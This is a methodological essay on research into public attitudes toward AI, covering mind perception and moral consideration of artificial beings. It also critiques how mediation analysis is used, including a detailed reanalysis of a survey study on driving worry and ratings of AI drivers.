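| "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans" (substratism) | "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too" (exclusion, reversed) |
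| "To what extent does the average robot have consciousness?" (anthropomorphism) | How far AIs are capable of "having feelings" (mind perception) |
| Sophia is able to experience pain (experience) | Sophia can be hurt "by inflicting pain on her" (moral status) |

Anyone who agrees with the first statement on substratism has already given most of an answer about moral consideration. The coefficients fit this interpretation, since the association is strongest where the wording is most similar. Substratism has a coefficient of 0.48 for excluding AIs from fair treatment and −0.30 for seeing minds in future AIs. For moral expansiveness, a scale that covers refugees, chickens and apple trees as well as AIs, the coefficient is only −0.18 and is no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. The 0.48 is therefore poor evidence that reducing prejudice against silicon would increase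 moral consideration, because the two would largely be the same change in attitude.

Mind perception raises a similar problem of definition. Pauketat and Anthis ran a factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, and concluded that moral consideration has three dimensions: practical consideration (fairness, rights and policy), the breadth of a person's moral circle, and mind perception. By this definition, someone who sees a mind in an AI is already giving it a kind of moral consideration, so seeing the mind can't also be the cause of that consideration. Yet Anthis and colleagues later listed mind perception among the drivers of moral attitudes. The same correlation can therefore appear in one paper as agreement between two parts of an attitude and in another as evidence that one attitude causes another.

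The factor analysis supports treating perceived feelings and moral consideration as separate. Ratings of AIs' emotions had loadings of 0.86 to 0.93 on their own factors and close to zero on the practical factor, which covers fairness, rights and policy. (A loading measures how strongly an item is associated with a factor.) Two items loaded on both kinds of factor. They asked whether the feelings of current AIs, and those of future AIs, are "worth the same as human feelings". The item on current AIs loaded at 0.34 on the practical factor and 0.45 on the factor for current AIs' emotions. The item on future AIs loaded at 0.62 on the practical factor and 0.33 on the factor for future AIs' emotions. This overlap is unsurprising, since a respondent who thinks that AIs feel nothing can hardly say that their feelings have equal worth. A study of whether perceived feelings lead to moral consideration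 would do better without such items.

In the Polish study, perceived experience and moral status correlate at 0.65, but this figure is inflated because the two measures overlap: one of the six status items is about inflicting pain. If that item correlated at 0.8 with the experience index, which would be high, and the six status items all correlated equally with one another, removing it would lower the correlation to about 0.54. The overlap therefore explains only part of the relationship.

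### When moral treatment comes first

Moral judgements may also affect how much mind people see in AI. The literature review in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) describes mind perception as facilitating moral consideration, but it also cites experiments in which harming or helping an artificial agent led people to attribute more mind to it.

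This line of research began with *The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013). In four experiments, people who learned of intentional harm to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state attributed more mind to the victim. In one story, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, a nurse deliberately unplugged a vegetative patient's food supply. Readers of that version attributed more mind to the patient than readers of a version in which the nurse did her job. The researchers propose that people think of a moral act as having one party who acts and another who is affected, so when something looks cruel but has no obvious victim, people imagine that the target can suffer.

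Pictures can have a similar effect. In *Avatars in Pain*, Swiderska and Küster (2018) compared robotic and human-like avatars with and without a facial wound. They found that the wound led people to attribute more mind to the avatars.

In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) repeated the robot experiment twice, with 429 and 677 participants. Participants read about a robot named George, whose keeper regularly stabs a scalpel into its sensors in one version and re-oils its circuits in the other. Those who read about the stabbing rated George as more capable of feeling pain, and the researchers found no evidence that this effect was stronger when George could detect and show emotions.

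Harm indirectly increased how much mind people saw in George overall, by making them think it more capable of pain, but its direct effect was negative. Among people who thought George equally capable of pain, those who had read about the abuse saw less mind in it overall. The separation into direct and indirect effects is less certain than the effect on pain, because the researchers randomised the harm but only measured perceived pain.

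Treating a robot kindly also seems to lead people to see more of a mind in it, though the evidence is thinner. Tanibe and colleagues asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's household robot had broken down. Those who imagined repairing it themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it to the next room. There was no such difference when the relative did the repair. The effect on the full index of experience was weaker and not significant at the usual level (p = 0.087). The researchers also dropped people who gave wrong answers about the story, and exclusions made after random assignment can leave the groups no longer comparable.

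People who imagined doing the repair also attributed more moral rights to the robot. Tanibe and colleagues interpret this in line with the standard hypothesis, that helping led people to see the robot as capable of pleasure, which led them to attribute moral rights to it. But helping might equally have made people feel responsible for the robot, which might then have led them to see it as capable of pleasure. Because participants were randomly assigned, we can conclude that imagining the repair affected both answers, but we can't tell which effect came first.

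The harm and help experiments randomise what happens to a robot in a story, not the respondent's moral consideration for it. The story can also convey information about the robot. If a man regularly stabs a robot's sensors, a reader may infer that he believes the robot can feel it, and may come to believe so too. That reader would see more mind in the robot without having become more concerned about it. The experiments make it likely that moral situations affect mind perception, but they don't show how much of a survey correlation is due to this effect.

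Research on animals suggests a motive for seeing less mind. Pauketat and Anthis cite Bastian and colleagues (2012), who connect eating meat with denying minds to the animals people eat. Someone who intends to keep eating beef has a motive to believe that cows feel little, and someone whose business depends on AI agents working around the clock has a similar motive to believe that the agents feel nothing. In both cases, the belief about the mind follows the decision about how to treat the animal or the AI.

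Harm can raise or lower how much mind people see in a victim. In the fifth experiment in *The Harm-Made Mind*, people attributed less mind to conscious victims after seeing them harmed, in line with older findings on dehumanisation. Ward and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how much mind the victim seemed to have at the start. If more people come to think of AIs as conscious, stories of mistreatment could begin to lower how much mind they see in AIs instead of raising it.

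### If both directions operate

Suppose that seeing more mind in AI increases moral consideration, and that moral consideration increases the mind people see:

consideration = b × mind + other influences

mind = a × consideration + other influences

If the two sets of other influences are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the two attitudes is:

(a + b) / √((1 + a²)(1 + b²))

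Pauketat and Anthis found a correlation of 0.60 between perceiving mind in future AIs and supporting AI rights policies. Many different pairs of effects, one in each direction, can produce that correlation. The last column of the table gives the eventual result of a campaign that directly raises perceived mind by one unit, including the effects of the two attitudes on each other.

| Effect of mind on consideration (b) | Effect of consideration on mind (a) | Correlation | Rise in consideration after the campaign |
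|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |

A survey of any size would give the same result in every row, but the campaign would work well in the first row and have no effect in the last. The correlation can also understate the campaign's effect. If moral consideration slightly reduced perceived mind (a = −0.2), the effect of perceived mind on consideration (b) would have to be about 1.12 to produce a correlation of 0.60, and the campaign would raise consideration by about 0.9.

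Researchers sometimes assume that two factors influence each other but model only one direction. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) presents a diagram in which psychological factors and expectations about the future influence each other. It then uses mind perception, among other variables, to predict expectations in the 2021 and 2023 waves of the AIMS survey (2,401 respondents in total). Respondents imagined a future in which sentient AIs are widespread. Those who saw more mind in current AIs were more likely to think that the welfare of AIs would be an important social issue (a correlation of 0.49) and that advocacy for AI rights would be necessary (0.51). The regressions can't separate the effect of mind perception on expectations from the effect of expectations on mind perception.

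Respondents who saw more mind in current AIs were also more likely to expect people to treat sentient AIs cruelly (a correlation of 0.36). They might be inferring this from how humans treat animals. If some respondents tended to choose high numbers throughout the survey, that would also contribute to all three correlations.

### AI use and attributed consciousness

In the same survey data, people who had more contact with AI also tended to see more mind in it. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis measured exposure by averaging how often respondents said they interact with AI or robotic devices and how often they said they read or watch material about them. Exposure correlated at 0.40 with mind perception and at 0.41 with an index of anthropomorphism, which includes ratings of how far the average robot has consciousness. In the smaller 2022 study, people who had more contact with AI also saw more mind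 in future AIs (a coefficient of 0.19 after controlling for demographics) and were less inclined to exclude AIs from fair treatment (−0.19).

Using a chatbot could well lead people to attribute consciousness to it. *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020) notes that attributing mental capacities to non-humans helps people explain and predict their behaviour, and frequent users have more behaviour to explain. But people who already believe that a chatbot understands them have more reason to confide in it, and so use it more. An interest in science fiction could also produce the correlation even if neither effect exists, especially since watching films about robots counts towards the exposure score.

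These figures are weak evidence about chatbots in particular. Only 20% of respondents in the 2023 wave had ever talked with an AI, so most of the differences in exposure must come from other devices and the media. Talking with a chatbot may affect people more than either of these, or it may familiarize them with the chatbot's mistakes and make the chatbot seem less like a person.

Calculated from the published correlations, controlling for a general tendency to anthropomorphise reduces the coefficient of exposure on mind perception from 0.40 to about 0.15. The lower figure would be the better estimate if anthropomorphism were a stable trait that people had before they encountered AI. But the four questions in the anthropomorphism index are about whether robots, computers, AIs and digital simulations have consciousness, minds of their own, intentions and emotions, so holding the answers constant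 removes much of the attitude that exposure is supposed to explain.

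## What must be true for a mediation analysis to reveal a mechanism?

The Polish study of Sophia measured each route to moral status by multiplying the coefficients along it. This is the core of mediation analysis, the usual way to support a claim about a mechanism with survey data. Suppose the first cause X is whether someone reads a news article about an AI accident or one on another subject, the mediator M is perceived risk, and the outcome Y is support for regulating AI.

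### Two regressions and a product

Leaving out the constants, the researcher fits two equations:

M = aX + error

Y = c′X + bM + error

The slope a is the difference in perceived risk between people who read the accident article and people who read the other article. The slope b is the difference in support between people who read the same article but are one point apart in perceived risk. The product ab is the estimated indirect effect, and c′ is the estimated direct effect. If the article raises perceived risk by 0.5 points and each point of perceived risk goes with 0.4 points more support, the indirect effect is 0.20 points. In linear regressions with the same respondents and covariates, ab and c′ add up exactly to the total effect, which the researcher can also get by regressing Y on X alone.

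Most researchers then bootstrap the indirect effect. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculates ab. It does this perhaps 5,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the researcher reports mediation. The interval accounts for chance variation in who was sampled, but not for mistakes in the equations.

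Statistical mediation analysis is nearly 100 years old, according to Kenny (2025), but it became routine after Baron and Kenny published a simple procedure in 1986. Researchers first checked that X predicts Y, then that X predicts M, and finally that M predicts Y with X held constant. If all three results were statistically significant, they could interpret ab as the mediation effect. The paper had more than 17,000 citations by 2010, according to *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010), which also showed that the first check is unnecessary because a direct and an indirect effect can cancel out. Today many researchers use PROCESS, Andrew Hayes's add-on for the statistics programs SPSS, SAS and R, which runs the regressions and the bootstrap together.

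The recipe became much better known than its assumptions. Judd and Kenny had set out four of them in 1981: M affects Y and not the reverse, nothing else causes both, M is free of measurement error, and the effect of M on Y is the same whatever the value of X. The first version of the 1986 paper discussed confounding, but Baron and Kenny cut that section at the editor's suggestion. Kenny thinks this may be one reason so many later researchers overlooked confounding.

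### A state nobody can observe

Potential outcomes give the indirect effect a definition that does not depend on any regression. Let M(1) be the perceived risk that a person would report after reading the accident article, and M(0) the perceived risk that the same person would report after reading the other one. Let Y(x, m) be the person's support for regulation after reading article x with perceived risk at m. The average indirect effect is

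E[Y(x, M(1)) − Y(x, M(0))]

where E stands for the average over the population. The article stays the same in both terms, and only perceived risk changes.

The second term is the difficult one. When x is 1, it is Y(1, M(0)), the support of someone who has read about the accident but is exactly as worried as if they had not. The table shows all four combinations for one invented respondent, who rates support from 1 to 7.

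| | Perceived risk as after the accident article | Perceived risk as after the other article |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the accident article | 6 | 5 (nobody can observe this) |
| Reads the other article | 5 (nobody can observe this) | 4 |

The total effect on this person is 6 − 4 = 2. The indirect effect is 6 − 5 = 1, and the direct effect is 5 − 4 = 1.

Randomisation usually supplies a second group whose average can stand in for a missing potential outcome. No group can do this for Y(1, M(0)), because everyone who reads the accident article has the level of worry it leaves them with. A standard randomised experiment therefore identifies the total effect but neither of its two parts, as Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) point out in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*.

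The indirect effect may also depend on which article is held fixed. If the lower left value were 4 instead of 5, worry would increase this person's support only after they had read about the accident, perhaps because the article described a law that would have prevented it. The two regressions above assume this doesn't happen. Researchers can relax the assumption by adding the product of X and M to the second equation.

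Mediation analysis estimates the missing outcome from other people's answers. Suppose that 70% of those who read the accident article are worried about AI, compared with 40% of those who read the other article. Among readers of the accident article, support averages 5 for the worried and 3 for the unworried, so the group's average is 4.4. To estimate what that average would have been with the other group's level of worry, the researcher keeps the same two scores but assumes that 40% are worried and 60% are not, which gives 3.8. The estimated indirect effect is the difference, 0.6 points.

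This calculation uses the unworried readers' answers to estimate how some of the worried readers would have answered if the article had not worried them. The estimate is valid only if the two groups are otherwise alike in the ways that affect their views on regulation.

### Sequential ignorability

Imai and colleagues proved in 2010 that an assumption called sequential ignorability is enough to identify the indirect effect. It says that, given the measured covariates, neither the first cause nor the mediator shares unmeasured causes with what follows it. In symbols, with C for covariates that X has not affected and ⊥ for statistical independence, it has two parts:

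{Y(x′, m), M(x)} ⊥ X | C

Y(x′, m) ⊥ M(x) | X = x, C

There must also be people at every relevant level of M in both groups, or there would be nobody to borrow answers from.

The first part requires that, among people with the same covariates, X (whether someone reads the accident article) is unrelated to how worried they would be after either article and to how much regulation they would want. This holds by design if researchers assign the articles at random. In a cross-sectional survey, X might instead be how much news about AI people say they read. People who follow politics closely may read more of this news and also favour regulation for unrelated reasons, so the researcher would have to measure political interest well and adjust for it.

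The second part is that perceived risk, M, must be as good as random among people who read the same article and have the same covariates. Randomising the articles does not ensure this. Someone who finishes the accident article very worried must not differ from a calmer reader with the same covariates in any other way that affects support for regulation. General distrust of technology would violate this, because it makes people more worried and more supportive of regulation whichever article they read.

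Imai and colleagues (2011) discuss an immigration experiment that closely resembles this one. Brader, Valentino and Suhay (2008) randomly assigned news stories about a white or a Latino immigrant, then measured anxiety and opinions on immigration. They concluded that threatening stories about Latino immigrants made people more anxious, and that anxiety increased opposition to immigration. But people with a fearful disposition or a conservative ideology may be more anxious and more opposed to immigration after either story. A fearful disposition could affect answers about AI in the same way.

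A further restriction is easy to miss. The covariates in C may not include anything that X itself has changed. Suppose that the accident article also makes people distrust AI companies, and that this distrust increases both perceived risk and support for regulation:

article → distrust of companies → perceived risk → support

distrust of companies → support

Distrust is then a confounder of perceived risk and support. If the researcher leaves it out, the second part of sequential ignorability fails. Adjusting for it doesn't satisfy the assumption either, because the article changed people's distrust.

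If every effect is linear and the same for everyone, the researcher can treat distrust as a second mediator and estimate three indirect routes: through distrust alone, through perceived risk alone, and through distrust and then perceived risk. Without such extra assumptions, even unlimited data would not determine the size of the indirect effect through perceived risk.

This restriction is especially hard to meet when X is a trait that people have had for years. For example, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues linked education to support for AI use through perceived benefit. But education also affects people's occupations, incomes and knowledge of AI, and each of these could change both how much benefit people see in AI and whether they support its use.

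### What a shared cause does to the estimates

The size of the error is easy to work out in the linear case. Suppose that researchers assign the article at random and that the true equations are:

M = aX + e

Y = c′X + bM + f

Here e is everything besides the article that affects perceived risk, and f is everything besides the article and perceived risk that affects support. If distrust of technology contributes to both, e and f will be correlated. We can write this as f = de + u, where d measures the strength of the connection and u is noise unrelated to X and M.

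The first equation says that e = M − aX. Substituting this into the second gives:

Y = c′X + bM + d(M − aX) + u

Y = (c′ − ad)X + (b + d)M + u

Because the remaining noise is unrelated to both predictors, the regression will give b + d instead of b as the coefficient of perceived risk, and c′ − ad instead of c′ as the direct effect. The estimated indirect effect is then a(b + d), which is too large by ad. The direct effect is too small by the same amount, so the total effect is still correct.

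Suppose the article raises perceived risk by half a point (a = 0.5) but has no effect on support for regulation, either through perceived risk (b = 0) or in any other way (c′ = 0). With d = 0.4, the regression gives perceived risk a coefficient of 0.40. The estimated indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 and the estimated direct effect is −0.20, although both true effects are zero.

In this example, fear of AI did not increase support for regulation, and nothing else in the article reduced it. A researcher who obtained these results might still infer both effects and conclude that they cancelled out. Kenny calls this pattern of opposing effects inconsistent mediation and warns that an omitted common cause can produce it.

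The false direct effect is surprising, since participants were randomly assigned an article. *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) explains it with two calculus students who studied for the same number of hours, although only one had weekly quizzes. The student without quizzes probably loves maths more, so she will probably do better in the exam. Likewise, if two people are equally worried about AI but only one has read about the accident, the other must have a different reason to worry. A likely reason is distrust of technology, which also tends to make people want more regulation. Among equally worried people, then, those who read about the accident tend to want less regulation, so the regression gives the article a negative coefficient. Perceived risk is a collider between the article and distrust.

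The same algebra can produce other false conclusions. In every row of the next table, the article raises perceived risk by 0.5 points.

| True effect of perceived risk (b) | True direct effect (c′) | Shared causes (d) | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated direct effect | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | Full mediation (correct) |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 | Full mediation (false) |
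| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.20 | Two opposing effects (false) |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | No mediation (false) |

The estimates in the first two rows are identical, although perceived risk transmits the whole effect in the first row and none of it in the second. Simonsohn simulated a case like the second, and a mediator that did nothing appeared to account for 100% of the effect.

The last row requires a factor that makes people see more risk but want less regulation. Knowledge of AI is a candidate, since people with higher AI literacy in the Chinese survey reported both more risk and more acceptance of AI. A regression can also miss real mediation when effects vary between people. The lecture notes *Topics III* include a simulation in which X affects Y entirely through M, but the regression gives M a coefficient of exactly zero.

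A value of 0.4 for d is not extreme. If e and u each have a standard deviation of one, the errors in the two equations correlate at about 0.37. In the earlier example, a shared answering habit alone made two unrelated indexes correlate at 0.32.

### Larger samples and better measures

Under the same conditions, with half the sample reading each article, the approximate 95% intervals for the false indirect effect of 0.20 would be:

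| Respondents | Interval |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 to 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 to 0.22 |

None of the intervals contains the true value, which is zero. With 200 respondents, about 94% of studies would find both a and b statistically significant and so report an indirect effect that does not exist. Adding respondents only narrows the intervals around the wrong number, because the estimate converges on a(b + d) rather than ab.

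Researchers can estimate the sum b + d from the data, but not b and d separately. A coefficient of 0.40 could mean that b is 0.4 and d is zero, that each is 0.2, or that b is −0.2 and d is 0.6. Imai and colleagues proved that without the second part of sequential ignorability, the data place no limits on the indirect effect, even when X is randomised and every relationship is linear. Sensitivity analysis therefore calculates how strong the shared causes would have to be to overturn a result.

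A partial exception arises when researchers already know that X can affect Y only through M. The true direct effect is then zero, so an estimate of −0.20 is a sign of confounding. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Under further assumptions, researchers can jointly test whether mediation is full and whether the mediator and the outcome are free of unmeasured common causes, though a failed test would not show which of the two conditions was false. The further assumptions matter because a real direct effect and a false one can cancel, as they do in the second row of the table, where the estimate looks perfect. Few researchers could know in advance that an article about an AI accident affects opinion only through perceived risk, since it might also make readers angry or give them the idea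 that regulation is possible.

Measurement error usually works in the opposite direction. In the first row of the table, perceived risk mediates the whole effect. If random error makes up 30% of the variance in measured perceived risk among people who read the same article, the coefficient of perceived risk falls from 0.40 to 0.28, the indirect effect falls from 0.20 to 0.14, and a false direct effect of 0.06 appears. Kenny notes that measurement error and confounding can partly offset each other, but researchers can't assume that the two biases are the same size.

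In a cross-sectional survey, nobody has randomised X, so the slope a may be wrong as well. The strength of a route is the product of its two slopes, so errors in both compound. In the Polish study, the strongest route to moral status was 0.59 × 0.59, or about 0.35. If shared causes contributed 0.20 to the second slope, the true strength would be 0.23. If they contributed 0.20 to both slopes, it would be 0.15, less than half the published figure.

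### Is the method worth using?

Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, argue that the usual method of mediation analysis relies on implausible assumptions. They write that statisticians have said so for decades but researchers have largely ignored them, and that few issues of the leading journals in social and personality psychology lack such an analysis. They prefer experiments that add or remove features of the treatment expected to affect particular mediators.

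Reviews of published work suggest that researchers do neglect these assumptions. Kenny describes a review by Gelfand and colleagues of 50 randomly sampled mediation studies published in 2002. Seven mentioned confounding, one mentioned measurement error in the mediator, and more than half used cross-sectional data. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* covered another 50 studies. Of these, 96% said in the title or abstract that they were investigating a mechanism, but 64% measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time, so in those studies the outcome may have affected the mediator.

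A mediation analysis can also mislead when it leaves out the true mediator. Fiedler, Harris and Schott (2018), in *Unwarranted inferences from statistical mediation tests*, point out that a mediation test assumes its model is correct. A test of perceived risk does not compare it with other possible mediators, yet researchers often conclude from a significant result that they have found the true one. Suppose the accident article increases support for regulation only by making people angry at AI companies, and angry people also rate AI as riskier. A study that measured perceived risk but not anger would wrongly find that perceived risk mediates the effect.

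Kenny replies that the critics object to careless mediation analysis and do not want researchers to give it up. Science needs some way to study causes that researchers cannot or should not manipulate, and even cross-sectional data can sometimes help. Kenny's example is a study of 155 couples, in which Riggs and colleagues (2011) asked whether childhood abuse lowers satisfaction with a relationship by changing how people form attachments. The abuse came first, and attachment style probably affects satisfaction more than the reverse. This is a reasonable argument about the direction of causation, but it does not rule out confounding. Depression, for instance, could affect how people remember their childhood, how they describe their attachments and how satisfied they are now.

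In their 2011 paper, Imai and colleagues also criticise standard practice, but they call the study of mechanisms "too important to abandon". *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, recommends stating the causal aim and assumptions, checking how well the findings hold up if the assumptions fail, and following the AGReMA reporting guideline.

Kenny endorses similar advice that authors should list the specific assumptions under which their estimate is a causal effect. In the AI example, a researcher could write that perceived risk accounts for 0.20 points of the article's effect, provided that readers of the same age, party and prior distrust of technology differ in perceived risk only for reasons unrelated to their views on regulation. Critics could then look for violations of that assumption. The researcher could also make the assumption more plausible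 by measuring perceived risk and support for regulation before anyone read an article. The article can't have changed those earlier answers, so the researcher can adjust for them.

An experiment on attitudes to the Ku Klux Klan shows how an argument about a particular confounder can strengthen a mediation claim. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) had 136 students watch one of two newscasts about a Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. In a reanalysis by Imai and colleagues, the public order version raised the importance students gave to public order by 0.67 points and reduced their tolerance of the Klan by 0.54 points, although the second difference was not statistically significant. The estimated indirect effect through concern for public order was −0.51, which implies a b of about −0.76.

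Political ideology is an obvious confounder. Conservatives tend to care more about public order and are, in some cases, more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. That makes d positive, so confounding by ideology would hide part of a negative effect instead of creating one. Other confounders, such as a strong commitment to civil liberties, could bias the estimate in the opposite direction by making students less concerned about public order and more tolerant of the rally.

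Researchers who study fear of AI can seldom make this argument, because distrust of technology raises both perceived risk and support for regulation, creating a correlation between them that can be mistaken for the effect the researchers are looking for.

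## Can statistical checks rescue a cross-sectional mediation claim?

Researchers with only a cross-sectional survey can't randomise anything, but they can run statistical checks on a mediation analysis. Rafe and Das (2026) ran ten such checks in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor*. They used a Pew survey of 5,410 US adults from August 2024 to study whether people who worry about bad driving where they live are more willing to believe that AI could drive better.

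The model has three main variables. Driving worry combines ratings of six local problems, such as speeding and drivers using cellphones. Enthusiasm for AI combines seven items, including whether respondents are more excited or more concerned about AI. The outcome is whether respondents think AI would drive someone from one place to another better or worse than a person, on a scale from 1 (worse) to 4 (better), with "not sure" counted as 2. About 5,160 people answered enough questions to be included in the regressions.

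| Path | Estimate | t |
|---|---|---|
| Driving worry → enthusiasm for AI (a) | −0.075 | −5.18 |
| Enthusiasm for AI → rating of AI driving (b) | 0.338 | 21.53 |
| Driving worry → rating of AI driving, direct (c′) | 0.037 | 2.32 |
| Indirect effect (ab) | −0.025 | |
| Total effect | 0.012 | |

The bootstrap interval for the indirect effect (−0.033 to −0.013) excludes zero, but the total effect is not significant. Rafe and Das conclude that driving worry makes people more favourable to AI drivers but also reduces their enthusiasm for AI in general, and that the two effects nearly cancel out. Both effects are tiny. Worry and enthusiasm each have a standard deviation close to 1, so someone who is one standard deviation more worried would rate AI driving 0.025 points lower because of reduced enthusiasm.

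The paper says that its cross-sectional design "precludes causal inference". Yet because b is so much larger than c′, it also suggests that improving people's AI literacy may do more for acceptance of self-driving cars than reducing their worries about local driving. That advice makes sense only if enthusiasm for AI changes how people rate AI drivers.

### Reversing the arrows

Rafe and Das also estimated the model with the first two variables swapped, so that enthusiasm for AI affects driving worry, which affects ratings of AI driving. The indirect effect was −0.003, compared with −0.023 for the original order (−0.025 elsewhere in the paper). They conclude that an effect eight times larger "supports the proposed causal ordering".

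Both versions contain the same regression for the outcome, with worry and enthusiasm as predictors. Swapping the two variables only changes which of its coefficients goes into the product:

original order: −0.075 × 0.338 ≈ −0.025

swapped order: −0.075 × 0.037 ≈ −0.003

The first number in the second line should strictly be the slope of worry on enthusiasm, but that slope is also about −0.07 because the two scores have very similar standard deviations. The products therefore differ almost entirely because 0.338 is much larger than 0.037. Enthusiasm for AI in general is much more closely related to ratings of AI driving than worry about local drivers is. This would be true whether worry reduced enthusiasm, enthusiasm reduced worry, or neither affected the other.

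Three variables have six possible orders. The next table gives the indirect effect for each order, in standard deviations, calculated from the published t-values with the covariates held constant.

| Assumed order | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| worry → enthusiasm → rating | −0.021 |
| enthusiasm → worry → rating | −0.002 |
| rating → enthusiasm → worry | −0.023 |
| rating → worry → enthusiasm | −0.001 |
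| worry → rating → enthusiasm | 0.003 |
| enthusiasm → rating → worry | 0.010 |

If the largest indirect effect showed the true causal order, the order in the third row would be correct. People would first form a view of AI drivers, this would change how they feel about AI in general, and that would change how dangerous they find the local roads. The last step is hard to believe given what we know about people, but nothing in the table is evidence against it.

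*Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class* (Cintron and Thoemmes, 2026) notes that some reviewers still ask authors to reverse arrows to find the best model. It shows why this fails with an invented example in which the true model is known: X affects M, and both affect Y. X correlates at 0.10 with M and 0.74 with Y, and M correlates at 0.47 with Y. The indirect effect of X on Y through M is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. Reversing the arrow between M and Y produces a false model in which Y is the mediator, with an indirect effect of about 0.74 × 0.88 = 0.65, 16 times as large as the true one.

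Swapping the order of the variables sometimes barely changes the indirect effect. In *The indirect association between psychological resilience and prosocial behavior through cognitive reappraisal*, a study of Chinese college students, the indirect effect was 0.180 in the proposed order and 0.183 with the first two variables swapped.

### Why fit indices cannot choose

All six orders in the table above are equivalent models, which means they can reproduce the same correlations. A fit index measures how closely a model's implied correlations match those in the data. A mediation model with a direct effect has three slopes, enough to match the three correlations among its three variables perfectly whichever way the arrows run.

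Poor fit can count against a model that leaves out an arrow. A model in which M fully mediates the effect of X on Y has no direct arrow from X to Y, which implies that the correlation between X and Y equals the X-M correlation times the M-Y correlation. If the data clearly show otherwise, the model is wrong. But a model in which M is a confounder that causes both X and Y implies the same equality, so this test can't distinguish the two models.

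Model fit may not show which of two mediators comes first, as in a study of athletes who use wearable devices. *The associations between wearable device feedback perception and athletes' training load management* tested a chain through two mediators, athletes' understanding of their physiological data and how well they managed their own recovery. The researchers compared models on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower values are better. Dropping the chain raised the AIC from 613.18 to 622.07, which suggests that the two mediators are related, but reversing their order left it at exactly 613.18. The indirect effect was 0.065 in the proposed order and 0.028 in the reverse order, a bigger difference than chance would easily explain, but the researchers declined to treat it as evidence of direction. They said they kept their order on theoretical grounds.

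Rafe and Das also report good fit, with values of 0.995 for driving worry and 0.978 for enthusiasm on an index where 1 is perfect. These values come from two separate measurement models. The first tests whether the six driving items behave like measures of one thing, and the second does the same for the seven AI items. Neither model contains an arrow between worry and enthusiasm. The arrows in the main model come from two ordinary regressions. The paper reports no overall fit index for these regressions, and such an index would not have shown which way the arrows should point.

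### A shared cause of enthusiasm and ratings

Sensitivity analysis asks how much confounding would overturn the result. The version that Imai and colleagues developed uses ρ (rho), the correlation between e and f, the error terms in the previous section's equations for the mediator and the outcome. The usual analysis assumes that ρ is zero. Since the data can't show whether it is, the researcher tries different values and recalculates the indirect effect each time. With r for the correlation between M and Y among people with the same X, their formula can be written as:

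indirect effect = ab × [1 − (ρ / r) × √((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]

The bracket is 1 when ρ is zero, which gives the usual estimate. If ρ equals r, shared causes account for the entire relationship between the mediator and the outcome, so the bracket and b are both zero.

We can work out r for the driving study, since a partial correlation follows from a t-value and the degrees of freedom (here about 5,150):

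r = 21.53 / √(21.53² + 5,150) ≈ 0.29

The standardised coefficient and the variance explained lead to the same figure. The indirect effect would then change with ρ as follows.

| ρ | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.027 |
| 0 | −0.025 |
| 0.10 | −0.017 |
| 0.20 | −0.008 |
| 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.012 |

The paper, however, reports a value of −0.020 for the same quantity, the correlation between the mediator and outcome error terms that would reduce the indirect effect to zero. By the standard formula, this value is far too close to zero and has the wrong sign, since a negative correlation would make this indirect effect slightly stronger. The paper doesn't link to its code, so the source of the discrepancy is unclear. The reported value is close to the indirect effect in standard deviations (−0.021), but this could be a coincidence.

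Rafe and Das attribute the small value to a modest indirect effect. But in the standard analysis, the critical ρ depends only on the relationship between M and Y, not on the size of the indirect effect. An indirect effect that is tiny because a is tiny can still have a high critical ρ. The paper therefore makes its second path look much more fragile than it is.

To produce a ρ of 0.29, a single hidden cause would have to explain about 29% of the remaining variance in both enthusiasm for AI and ratings of AI driving. In the immigration experiment described in the previous section, which Imai and colleagues reanalysed, the threshold was 0.43, so the driving study is less robust on this measure. A shared cause is also plausible because the two variables are closely related. A general liking for technology would affect both, and the question about AI drivers could almost have been an eighth item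 in the enthusiasm index. But the question's correlation with the index is well below the loadings of its seven items, which range from about 0.50 to 0.81. This is some evidence that the question measures more than general enthusiasm.

If ρ were 0.29, the apparent direct effect of driving worry in favour of AI drivers would also shrink, from 0.037 to 0.012. That is the same as the total effect, which is not significant. The survey is thus compatible with driving worry having no effect on how people rate AI drivers, either directly or through enthusiasm.

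### The weaker first path

The analysis of ρ allows for hidden common causes of the mediator and the outcome, but it assumes that the first cause shares no hidden causes with either. This is reasonable when researchers randomise the first cause. It is the model's weakest assumption here because nobody randomised how much the people in the Pew survey worry about local driving.

| | Worry → enthusiasm | Enthusiasm → rating |
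|---|---|---|
| t | −5.18 | 21.53 |
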